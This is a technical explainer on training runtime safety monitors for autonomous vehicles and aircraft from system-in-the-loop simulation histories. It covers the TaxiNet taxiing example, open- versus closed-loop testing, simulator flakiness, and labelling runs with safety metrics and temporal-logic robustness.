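# Training runtime safety monitors on histories from system-in-the-loop simulation

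## Runtime safety monitors and why they are trained on simulated failures

A runtime safety monitor is a program that observes a system in operation and warns when it predicts that the system will break a safety requirement. Engineers attach these monitors to cars, aircraft and robots that contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on examples. One such component is a neural network that estimates a vehicle's position from a camera image. After a warning, the system carries out a fallback, a safe action such as stopping or handing control to a simpler controller.

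Many of these monitors are trained, which requires a large number of recorded runs in which the system broke its requirement. Real operation yields very few such runs, so developers run the system in a simulator and record the failures there.

### Why ordinary verification falls short

Conventionally, safety engineers specify what a part must do, build it, and check the result against the specification. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that this check loses its basis with a neural network, which has no explicit design derived from a specification. Developers train a network to recognise a runway centreline, for example, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to one. Established practice is to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to record each change clearly. But manufacturers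 of self-driving cars keep retraining their networks on data from their fleets, and a new set of weights comes with no documentation that a verifier could use.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that images have too many dimensions for anyone to validate a network over its whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The network's confidence score does not help much either, because a wrong answer can get a high score.

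Formal analysis can still help to some extent. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats an aircraft-steering network as a classifier over a few discrete positions and models the whole system as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The main challenge was modeling the camera and the network, the two parts that most need the analysis.

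### What the monitor and the fallback do

When engineers cannot prove that a learned component is safe, they can work on the parts around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends concentrating formal reasoning on the conditions for safe operation. It also recommends using monitors to observe the deployed system and switching to a verified safe controller when those conditions are about to fail.

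Terrosi and colleagues built a simple safety monitor for a simulated car. One neural network steers and brakes using camera images. The separate monitor uses LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, which the driving network does not use. If the monitor predicts that the network's next action would lead to a crash, it triggers emergency braking.

Such designs make the accident rate easier to estimate. Suppose the driving network lets a hazardous situation arise once every 1,000 km, and the monitor detects and defuses 99% of these situations, a share engineers call its coverage. The accident rate is then (1 − 0.99) × 1/1,000, or one accident per 100,000 km. Testers can estimate each factor with far less driving than estimating the accident rate directly would require. If the monitor is much simpler than the driver, they can also do a thorough verification of it once.

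Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory", because the monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the driver produces. Further training may remove the hazards that the monitor could handle and leave the ones that it could not. In their simulations, extra training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and in some cases the network considered alone became safer while the car as a whole became less safe. The vehicle was primitive and its training stopped early, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. A monitor's measured performance therefore applies to one version of the system and may not hold after the learned component is retrained.

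Overly cautious monitors also cause problems, since each false alarm stops the vehicle unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of verifiable monitors as a major bottleneck. The paper proposes letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designers of such architectures typically prohibit, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Trained monitors commonly use those outputs too, but the case for relying on these monitors rests largely on their measured accuracy.

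### The taxiing aircraft

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. Its learned component, a neural network called TaxiNet, receives images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, it estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline). An ordinary controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

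*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a concrete version: a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s down a runway at Grant County International Airport, with the steering rule

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where φ is the steering angle, p the estimated cross-track position and θ the estimated heading error. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) names two of the many events that can start it: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft away from the line, and centreline markings that are obscured or not visible.

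Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) set a safety limit of 5 m from the centreline in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, their study of a monitor that forecasts the aircraft's distance from the line. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was tighter, at 1.5 m, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). That requirement concerns how well the system tracks the line, so an aircraft 2 m off is performing badly but is still safe under the 5 m limit.

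### A wrong output is not yet a violation

If a self-driving car's object detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage ahead for a truck, the car may still keep a safe distance, as it would behind any truck. In that case, a monitor for detector errors should raise an alarm, but a monitor for collisions should not. Sharifi and colleagues use this example to argue that a monitor needs the system's operational context as well as the component's outputs. They also point out that systems made of reliable components still have accidents, because the components can interact unsafely.

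In the taxiing example, the effect of a network error depends on how long it lasts as well as its size. Suppose the network's position estimate is off by a constant b metres in every image and its heading estimate is exact. The aircraft rolls straight down the runway once the steering angle and the heading error are both zero. By the steering rule, this happens when the estimated position is zero, which puts the aircraft b metres from the centreline. A constant 3 m error is a serious fault in the network but leaves the aircraft inside the 5 m limit, while a constant 6 m error takes it outside. A 6 m error in a single image, with good estimates before and after, disturbs the steering for only one step before the next image corrects it. A monitor that scored each image separately would rate this single error as worse than the constant 3 m error and the same as any one image of the constant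 6 m error. To tell these cases apart, the monitor has to read a stretch of history and take account of where the aircraft is.

A popular kind of monitor checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the component's training data. But Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones lead to errors.

Most published monitors check a component rather than the whole system. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) tabulates 16 methods, which detect unusual inputs, novel object classes, adversarial images, corrupted data, missed objects and wrong classifications. None of them predicts whether the vehicle will break a safety requirement, partly because the survey covers only monitors of perception networks and leaves out methods that need data from training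 time. Newer work tries to fill this gap. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) predicts the system's future states from its recent ones, and raises an alarm when the predicted states come too close to breaking a formal safety requirement within the next H time steps.

### Where trained monitors came from

Safety monitors are older than machine learning in vehicles. They come from dependability engineering, which deals with systems that must keep working, or fail safely, when parts of them go wrong. Engineers in that field have called them safety kernels, safety managers and safety bags. The classical monitor checks a rule that experts wrote after a hazard analysis. For example, a monitor for an industrial robot that must not hit people can simply compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest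 obstacle that a laser detects. *EvoEye* (2026), which proposes a monitor for self-driving cars, gives time-to-collision as an example of a similar rule for cars and describes such rule-based monitors as efficient, interpretable and easy to deploy.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* why rule-based monitoring ran into trouble. A rule works when the monitor can measure the state of the system and its surroundings. When that state comes only from a neural network reading a camera, there is often no independent measurement to check it against. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking in a car. A laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be nearly useless. No one can write a usable safety rule directly over pixels or a network's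 activations either.

Researchers therefore turned to monitors that learn from data. Dario and colleagues sort today's monitors by what they check: whether operating conditions are still inside the operational design domain, whether the input resembles the training data, or whether this particular model will get the input wrong. They note that separate research communities have worked on these approaches largely in isolation. A monitor that forecasts violations does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because it uses both operating conditions and component behaviour and judges them by what happens to the vehicle.

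*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, 100 from the formal academic literature and 36 from "gray" sources such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. The number of publications rose from 2019 and was highest in 2024. Cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery, were the application in 26% of the formal studies. Safety violations were a motivation in 17% of the formal literature but only 8% of the gray, where declining model accuracy was the leading concern at 28%. These publication counts don't directly measure how many vehicles carry a monitor. The review also excluded work on large language models and papers that present only a method for detecting unusual inputs. Even so, the difference between the two literatures suggests that predicting safety violations is still more common in academic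 research than in industrial practice.

### Why the failures come from a simulator

A monitor can only learn to recognise an approaching violation from examples, and the better a system is, the fewer examples it produces. Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, or about 64 crashes of all kinds, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with a serious injury or death are far rarer. Waymo's own figures for Phoenix show 0.01 per million miles, or one per hundred million, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Vehicles break milder requirements more often, so examples of those violations are easier to collect, but crashes matter most for safety.

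Provoking violations on purpose is dangerous and expensive. Collecting a thousand real cases of the taxiing aircraft passing the 5 m limit would require letting an actual aircraft drift towards the runway's edge a thousand times, under different sky conditions and from different starting positions. A simulator can produce these violations overnight, using only computing time.

A simulator also supplies correct answers for training the monitor. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) note that engineers often define safety requirements over quantities that a vehicle cannot observe directly, such as its true distance from other traffic. A simulator computes those quantities to draw the scene, so developers can check every moment of a run against the requirement.

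Companies that assemble autonomous systems often buy learned components from third parties and, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, frequently receive neither the training data nor the network's architecture and weights. They therefore cannot test whether a new input resembles the training data or monitor the network's internal activity. Boeing, for example, gave a team at Berkeley an initial version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, and the team learned the details only after drawing conclusions from its first experiments. Using a simulator avoids much of this problem, because the company only needs to feed images to the component and record its estimates.

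The drawback of training monitors on simulated failures is the reality gap, the difference between how the system and its surroundings behave in the simulator and in the real world.

### The recipe in outline

Developers first connect the complete system to a simulator and run it through many scenarios, varying conditions such as cloud cover, the angle of the sun and the aircraft's starting position. The learned component's outputs steer the simulated aircraft and so affect the next image the component receives. For each run, the developers record these outputs, the conditions and the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. They label each moment by whether that distance exceeded the 5 m limit within the next few seconds. They then train a model to predict these violations from the data that will be available in operation, and deploy the model alongside the learned component, where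 a predicted violation triggers the fallback.

Different groups implement these steps differently. Sharifi and colleagues train neural networks that forecast a probability distribution for the distance. Nesterini and colleagues, working on self-driving cars, search for short logical formulas over the signals the car can observe, because an earlier method had produced decision trees with hundreds of nodes that people could hardly interpret. Before training, they cut the last h time steps from each recorded run so that the formula must predict the outcome before it occurs. They also let the developer set separate penalties for false alarms and missed violations. This matters in practice because safe runs greatly outnumber unsafe ones in their simulated data too, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right most of the time.

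## Running a system in a closed loop with a simulated environment

In system-in-the-loop simulation, a complete system runs in a simulated environment, and its outputs affect the inputs it receives next. Sharifi and colleagues produced the training data for their taxiing monitor this way. They had no access to Boeing's TaxiNet, so they used TinyTaxiNet, an open-source network with fewer layers and a smaller input. They connected it to X-Plane 11, a flight simulator that pilots use for training.

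### One step of the loop

At any moment X-Plane holds a full description of its simulated world, including the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day and the cloud cover. One step of the taxiing simulation then goes like this:

1. X-Plane renders the view from the aircraft's camera.
2. A short program crops the image, turns it grey and shrinks it, to 8 × 16 pixels in the version that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* describes.
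3. TinyTaxiNet estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from those pixels.
4. A proportional controller multiplies each estimate by a fixed number and adds the results to get a steering angle.
5. X-Plane moves the aircraft under that steering angle, and the next image shows the runway from the new position.

The last step closes the loop. If the network estimates that the aircraft is farther left than it is, the controller steers right, and the next image comes from a position the aircraft would not have reached with a correct estimate. The images depend on the network under test, so they cannot be prepared in advance.

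Developers can also replace one part of the loop and see what changes. The Berkeley team that tested Boeing's network used a toolkit called VerifAI, which sent starting conditions to a program inside X-Plane. That program placed the aircraft, let TaxiNet steer it for 30 seconds and reported the data needed to check the requirement. The team then repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors, not the steering controller, had caused the failures.

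*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaces part of the simulator, X-Plane's renderer, with a small neural network that generates a runway image for any position and heading. From nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with the generated images and with X-Plane's. The simpler loop also allowed a formal analysis, which guaranteed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error under 10° would be near the centreline within 16 seconds. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce.

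### What can stand in the loop

Engineers classify these simulations by how much of the real system they include. The car industry has long moved from virtual to physical tests in stages. Samak and Samak (2023), in *Autonomy Oriented Digital Twins for Real2Sim2Real Autoware Deployment*, list these stages as model, software, processor, hardware and vehicle in the loop.

| In the loop | What really runs | What stays simulated | What becomes realistic |
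|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A mathematical model of the controller | Everything else | The control logic |
| Software | The system's actual code | Computer, sensors, vehicle, surroundings | Software faults and interactions between programs |
| Processor | The code on the vehicle's type of chip | Sensors, vehicle, surroundings | Computing time and rounding of numbers |
| Hardware | The physical control unit and its connections | Vehicle and surroundings | Signal delays and lost messages |
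| Vehicle | A physical vehicle in a test area | The scene and its sensor data | Tyres, inertia, friction |

The TinyTaxiNet set-up uses software-in-the-loop simulation. The network and controller run as real code, while X-Plane simulates the camera, the aircraft and the sky.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing lets engineers study faults in sensors and wiring without endangering a real car. Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026), in *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, built a test rig around a gasoline engine controller. The controller ran on its own machine, while a second machine simulated the engine, the rest of the car, the driver and the traffic in real time. The two exchanged signals over a CAN bus, the network that connects control units in a car.

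The team injected faults by altering the signals on that bus during a simulated drive, which required no change to the controller's program or the vehicle model. The faults included constant offsets, frozen values, noise, and delayed or dropped messages. The team defined nine types of fault and 15 combinations, applied them to the accelerator pedal and engine speed sensors, and recorded measurements every 0.01 seconds.

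Fault injection produces labelled data quickly because engineers decide when each fault starts. But the labels only record that a fault was present, so developers training a safety monitor still have to check what the car did afterwards. Engineers also have to list the faults to inject. The taxiing simulation doesn't need a list of errors, because the network makes errors on its own when it processes images it handles badly.

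With a physical vehicle in the loop, the simulator doesn't need to model the vehicle's physics. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins...*, drove 1/10-scale cars around a 7 by 3 m lab floor while the simulator Prescan supplied them with sensor data from a virtual neighbourhood of 70 by 30 m. A motion-tracking system measured where each car went, and Prescan moved the car's virtual counterpart to match. The cars' motion therefore included the effects of tyre behaviour, inertia, friction and slack in the transmission, which the standard equations for a car's movement leave out. However, a small car's tyres and inertia differ from those of a full-size car, so the tests still differ somewhat from full-size driving.

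Physical hardware also cannot run faster than real time. Sharifi and colleagues recorded 1,996 taxiing runs of about 200 seconds each, which would take about 111 hours on a single hardware rig. Software in the loop is easier to scale because developers can run many copies of the simulator at once.

### Why the loop has to be closed

In an open-loop test, developers feed a component recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the correct answers. This is easy to do at scale because they can use real photographs and process thousands of them in parallel. But the outputs don't affect later inputs, and a small calculation for the taxiing aircraft shows how much the test misses as a result.

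*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* describes the aircraft's movement in each time step Δt with two equations:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. The speed v is 5 m/s, and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m. The steering rule given earlier, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, uses the network's estimates in place of the true p and θ.

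This example uses one-second steps and angles in degrees. Suppose the network always gets the distance exactly right but estimates the heading 9° too far to the left. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

In an open-loop test on images from a well-steered run, the heading estimate is off by 9° in both the first image and the hundredth, while the distance estimate is perfect throughout. The controller would steer about 4° to the right each time, but its commands don't turn the aircraft because the images are already recorded.

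In the closed loop the aircraft does turn:

| Time | True distance right of the line | True heading | Estimated heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0° | 9° left |
| 1 s | 0 m | 4.0° right | 5.0° left |
| 4 s | 1.5 m | 7.3° right | 1.7° left |
| 7 s | 3.3 m | 5.4° right | 3.6° left |
| 10 s | 4.5 m | 3.0° right | 6.0° left |
| 13 s | 5.1 m | 1.3° right | 7.7° left |

The aircraft passes the 5 m safety limit during the thirteenth second. It ends up rolling parallel to the centreline at a distance of 0.44 × 9 / 0.74 ≈ 5.35 m, where the correct distance estimate pushes the steering left as hard as the wrong heading estimate pushes it right. Without the distance estimate, the controller would turn the aircraft until it pointed 9° to the right, and the aircraft would then move sideways at 0.78 m per second until it left the runway.

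Similarly, Sharifi and colleagues observed that in many of their simulations the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 m from it.

### How often open-loop tests miss failures

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of three publicly available networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn images from a car's front camera directly into a steering angle. They tested each network in 90 driving scenarios in Prescan. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane's centre.

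They chose the 2.5° limit to match the 1 m limit. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, which they took as a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If it heads 2.5° off course for that long, it moves about 1 m sideways.

| Network | Scenarios failed in the closed loop | Of these, passed in the open loop | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 | 53% |
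| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 | 79% |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 | 70% |

In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane's centre. The reverse happened only twice, once for Autumn and once for Komanda, and both times the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit.

Both tests used images from the same simulator, so differences in image quality cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap does depend on the networks, which failed at least 80% of the scenarios. A better network would have fewer failures for the open-loop test to miss. Halving the open-loop limit also changed the counts, but Ul Haq and colleagues report that the overall result stayed the same.

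They also tried to save simulation time by learning which conditions, such as a straight road or rain, make the two tests agree. After more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation, no rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy, so a developer could not tell from the scenario whether it was safe to skip the closed loop.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion for planners, the programs that choose a car's path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. A common open-loop score, the distance between the planner's path and the path a human driver took, had almost no correlation with performance in closed-loop simulation.

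Part of the problem is the choice of score. Cao and colleagues also ran each planned path through a simplified simulation for a few seconds and scored the outcome, such as whether the car hit something or left the road. With that score, an open-loop test accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop results (R² = 0.7). Adding a second stage, which tests whether a planner can recover from a small deviation, raised this to 80%. For this stage, they generated camera images in advance from positions near the human driver's path and gave most weight to those closest to where the planner's own path had ended. The whole method needs about a sixth as many interactions with the environment as closed-loop simulation.

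In each stage of this two-stage method, the planner chooses one path, and the simulated car follows it for four seconds while the planner receives no new input. The method therefore falls just outside system-in-the-loop simulation. It works well for ranking planners but would be a poor source of training data for a monitor, because each stage contains only one planner output and a monitor needs a series of them.

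### Time steps, resets and faulty scenarios

A simulator advances in steps, and each step has to wait for the system's response to the previous one. Cao and colleagues note that realistic driving simulation is slow because it usually requires at least ten steps per second. The recorded history can be coarser. Sharifi and colleagues recorded the taxiing aircraft once per second, so the monitor has no information about what happens between records.

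Whether one second is short enough depends on how fast the system can get into danger. In the example above, the aircraft needed more than 12 seconds to cross the limit. A car travelling at 30 m/s with the same 9° heading error would move 4.7 m sideways in one second, so it could be off the road by the next record.

Developers also have to decide when a run ends. The Berkeley team stopped after 30 seconds, while Sharifi and colleagues let each run continue until the aircraft reached its destination on the runway. Their second data set, recorded by another group, consists of 31 laps by a self-driving car around a track in the Udacity simulator. Whenever the car left the track, the simulator put it back at the next waypoint and continued the lap.

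These resets leave jumps in the record. A model trained on the raw laps would learn that a car several metres off the road can be back on it a moment later. Sharifi and colleagues therefore cut each lap wherever the car had left the track, which gave them episodes lasting from 5 seconds to more than 100. They discarded those under 15 seconds, which had too few time steps for training, and divided the longest ones. This left 175 episodes with an average length of 17.5 seconds. Discarding short episodes probably removed some of the quickest failures, because an episode is short when the car leaves the track again soon after a reset.

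Some simulated crashes have nothing to do with the system under test. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built test scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by placing objects at the roadside. Of 23 candidate objects, seven passed every check beforehand but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In another scenario, oncoming cars that appeared 0.45 seconds apart ran into each other before the tested car arrived. Unless someone checks for these defects, they could end up in the training data as failures of the driving system.

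### When the same scenario ends differently

Rerunning a simulation can give a different result, even with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine calculated different results.

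That kind of variation does little harm to a monitor meant to warn before the first collision, because every run has the same history up to that point and then a collision. Variation that starts earlier is a bigger problem because it can affect whether a collision happens.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes two systems that can behave differently when the same test is repeated. One is a small wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, steered by a neural network. The robot's path can change because of rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, variation in the network's computing time, and delays between programs. The other system assigns lifts to waiting passengers. Its simulator gives the same result every time, but the assignment program uses a genetic algorithm, a search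 method with random steps, so it can make different choices for the same passengers.

The lift program's randomness belongs in the monitor's training data, since the program will behave just as randomly in a real building. The robot's case is less clear, because a real robot's network also takes a varying amount of time, but the delays on a busy simulation computer may be quite different.

Estimates differ widely on how often results vary. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were "flaky", meaning their outcome changed between repetitions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found a third of CARLA driving scenarios potentially flaky. Valle and colleagues cite another, by Amini and colleagues, in which the most serious form of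 flakiness affected up to 74% of tests in some configurations. These studies used different simulators and criteria, so the figures are hard to compare. Variation can sometimes be avoided. Bulat and colleagues found that the robot simulator Isaac Sim reproduced runs exactly on their equipment, so any remaining differences came from the robot's control policy.

One response is to discard the unstable tests, as the team behind the 1% to 5% figure did when it built its data set. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) takes a related approach, running each test in two simulators and favouring tests on which the two agree. Both methods suit finding faults that a developer can reproduce. They are risky for selecting a monitor's training data, because a test that sometimes ends safely and sometimes does not is often a close call, and a monitor needs to be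 trained on close calls.

Bulat and colleagues treat every run as one random draw and repeat each scenario with several seeds, which suits monitors better. If two of a scenario's five runs end in a violation, the best forecast at the start is a 40% chance of violation, and a yes-or-no label from any single run would be misleading. As a run continues, its history may show which outcome is more likely, and the forecast can become more definite. The drawback is that five runs per scenario require five times as much simulation as one.

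Valle and colleagues shortened failing tests by removing every part that the failure did not need, and the shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. These shortened runs would contain few of the long, uneventful stretches that make up most of normal operation, so developers would still need to train the monitor on full-length runs as well.

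## Recording an execution history and labelling it with a safety metric

To turn a simulated run into training data, developers store what happened at each time step and mark where the system broke its requirement. Sharifi and colleagues stored numbers rather than camera images, both for the taxiing aircraft and for the self-driving car in the Udacity simulator.

| What they stored | Taxiing aircraft | Lane-keeping car |
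|---|---|---|
| Component outputs, every second | Estimated distance from the centreline, estimated heading error | Estimated steering angle |
| Safety metric, every second | One value for distance, one for heading | One value for distance |
| Scenario parameters, once per run | Period of the day, cloud cover, starting distance, starting heading | Type of weather, its intensity, starting distance |

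A taxiing run of 200 seconds comes to about 800 values plus four scenario parameters.

### Cutting a run into past and future

A forecasting model learns from pairs, each consisting of a stretch of history and the values that followed it. At time t the model receives the records from t − k to t, where k sets the lookback. It has to predict the safety metric for the next h time steps, the forecast horizon:

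ŷ(t+1 … t+h) = g(h, y(t−k … t), o(t−k … t), x)

Here y is the safety metric, o the component's outputs, x the scenario parameters and g the model. The hat marks a prediction.

Developers make the pairs by sliding this window along the run. With nine records of history and a three-second horizon, each pair spans 12 records. If the window moves one second at a time, a run of 200 records yields 189 pairs, and 1,996 such runs yield about 377,000. Neighbouring pairs share 11 of their 12 records, so the data hold much less information than 377,000 independent pairs would.

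### From a requirement to a label

The aircraft has to stay within 5 m of the centreline. Sharifi and colleagues turn this requirement into a safety metric by subtracting the limit from the actual distance:

y = |p| − 5

where p is the aircraft's true position to the left or right of the line, in metres. The metric is −5 on the centreline and −0.2 at a distance of 4.8 m. Zero or more means a violation. A second requirement limits the heading error to 5°, and its metric is |θ| − 5, in degrees.

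The label for a window depends on the worst moment in the forecast horizon:

v = sign(max(y(t+1), …, y(t+h)))

The sign function here returns +1 for zero or more and −1 for negative values. The whole window is labelled a violation if the safety metric is negative in even one second.

The following values are invented. The horizon is three seconds.

| Time | True distance | Metric | Largest metric in the next 3 s | Label |
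|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.1 m | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 2 s | 4.3 m | −0.7 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 3 s | 4.5 m | −0.5 | 0.4 | +1 |
| 4 s | 4.8 m | −0.2 | 0.4 | +1 |
| 5 s | 5.2 m | 0.2 | 0.4 | +1 |
| 6 s | 5.4 m | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1 |
| 7 s | 5.1 m | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 8 s | 4.8 m | −0.2 | unknown | none |
| 9 s | 4.6 m | −0.4 | unknown | none |
| 10 s | 4.3 m | −0.7 | unknown | none |

The label depends only on where the aircraft will be in the future. At second 2 the aircraft is still 0.7 m inside the limit, but the label is +1 because the aircraft will cross the limit by second 5. At second 7 the aircraft is outside the limit, but the label is −1 because the aircraft will be back inside a second later.

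The last three seconds have no label because their horizon extends past the end of the run. Developers can usually discard such windows, but runs that end in a crash need care. If a run ends in a violation at second 10, the horizon at second 8 is incomplete but already contains the violation. The missing values could only raise the maximum, so the label is +1. Discarding every incomplete window would remove the moments just before each crash.

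Rescaling can also change what the labels mean. Sharifi and colleagues shifted and scaled each series before training so that large and small quantities carried similar weight. After such a shift, zero no longer marks the 5 m limit, so a forecast needs to be converted back to metres before its sign is meaningful.

### A number, a yes or no, or one verdict per run

A yes-or-no label is simpler than the metric, but it omits the distance to the limit. The window at second 1 came within 0.2 m of a violation, yet it gets the same −1 as a window in which the aircraft rolled exactly along the centreline. The metric differs by almost 5 m between these two windows, and a model trained to forecast it can learn from that difference. But such a model is also trained to fit differences that hardly matter for safety, such as whether the aircraft is 0.5 m or 1 m from the line.

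Some tasks have no obvious safety metric. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a robot's run as a failure if the robot has not completed its task, such as picking up a cup, by the end of the allotted time. This gives one label per run and doesn't require criteria for failure at each step.

Developers can still train a monitor that gives a score at every moment. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains such a monitor for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor learns to predict at each time step whether the run will end in failure.

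Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object to labelling every moment of a failed run "failure", because the robot often behaves normally at first. They went through recorded runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course and when it recovered, if it did. For a model called π0, their detector ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5% of the time on tasks it had not trained on. This fell to 80.1% when they replaced the rough step-by-step labels in the detector's first training stage with whole-run labels.

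Exact labels did not always help. A plain network trained only on frame-by-frame labels, which covered 15% of the runs, scored 61.8, while a detector with rougher but more numerous whole-run labels scored 76.6. For the taxiing aircraft, a simulator mostly removes this trade-off between exact labels and many labels, since it computes an exact metric for every second of every run with almost no extra work.

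Another compromise is a label that rises steadily during a failed run. *ReAP* (2026) uses 0 at the first time step and 1 at the last, which reflects that failures tend to become visible late. *ActProbe* (2026) compared a rising label with a constant one on three combinations of robot model and benchmark. On tasks from the training set, the results never differed by more than 4.1 points out of 100. The rising label does not depend on when events happen in the run, so a robot that drops its cup within the first two seconds gets the same label as one that drops it at the end.

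### Requirements with several conditions

Many requirements combine conditions or allow the system some time to meet them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators for "always", "at some point" and "until" that each take a time interval. Its robustness score measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a requirement. Simple rules give the score for a whole requirement from the scores of its parts.

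| Requirement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| A always, during an interval | The smallest score of A in the interval |
| A at some point in an interval | The largest score of A in the interval |

The last two rows follow from the two before them, because "always" is a chain of "and" over the time steps and "at some point" is a chain of "or" (*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification*, 2017).

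A positive robustness score means that the run satisfies the requirement; Sharifi and colleagues use the opposite sign. The score for "always within 5 m during the next three seconds" is the smallest value of 5 − |p| in those seconds, which is the largest safety metric with its sign reversed. At second 3 in the table, the score is −0.4. The window label is therefore a special case of robustness, except when the score is exactly zero. Sharifi and colleagues count zero as a violation, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive.

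The rule for "and" takes the smaller score, which can mislead when the parts have different units. Suppose a developer combines the distance and heading requirements but stores angles in radians, so that the 5° heading limit becomes 0.087. An aircraft that is 4.8 m from the line and points straight ahead has a distance score of 0.2 and a heading score of 0.087. The combined score is therefore 0.087, which reflects the perfect heading and not the dangerous position. Dividing each score by its limit fixes this by making the distance score 0.04 and the heading score 1.

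The Berkeley team needed the time operators because some of its runs started up to 8 m from the line and so failed the 1.5 m requirement at once. Its weaker requirement was that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and then stay there, which is the same as being within 1.5 m at every moment from second 10 onwards.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes software that stored one robustness score per run alongside the starting conditions. These records are enough to find which conditions lead to failure, but training a monitor requires a score for each time window, because a single score for a 30-second run doesn't show when something went wrong.

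*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) distinguishes space robustness, the score described above, from time robustness, which concerns shifts of events in time. One version of time robustness measures how long the current verdict will last. At second 2 in the table, the aircraft stays inside the limit for two more records, so its time robustness is 2 seconds. This may be more useful than space robustness when a fallback needs a fixed time to stop the aircraft.

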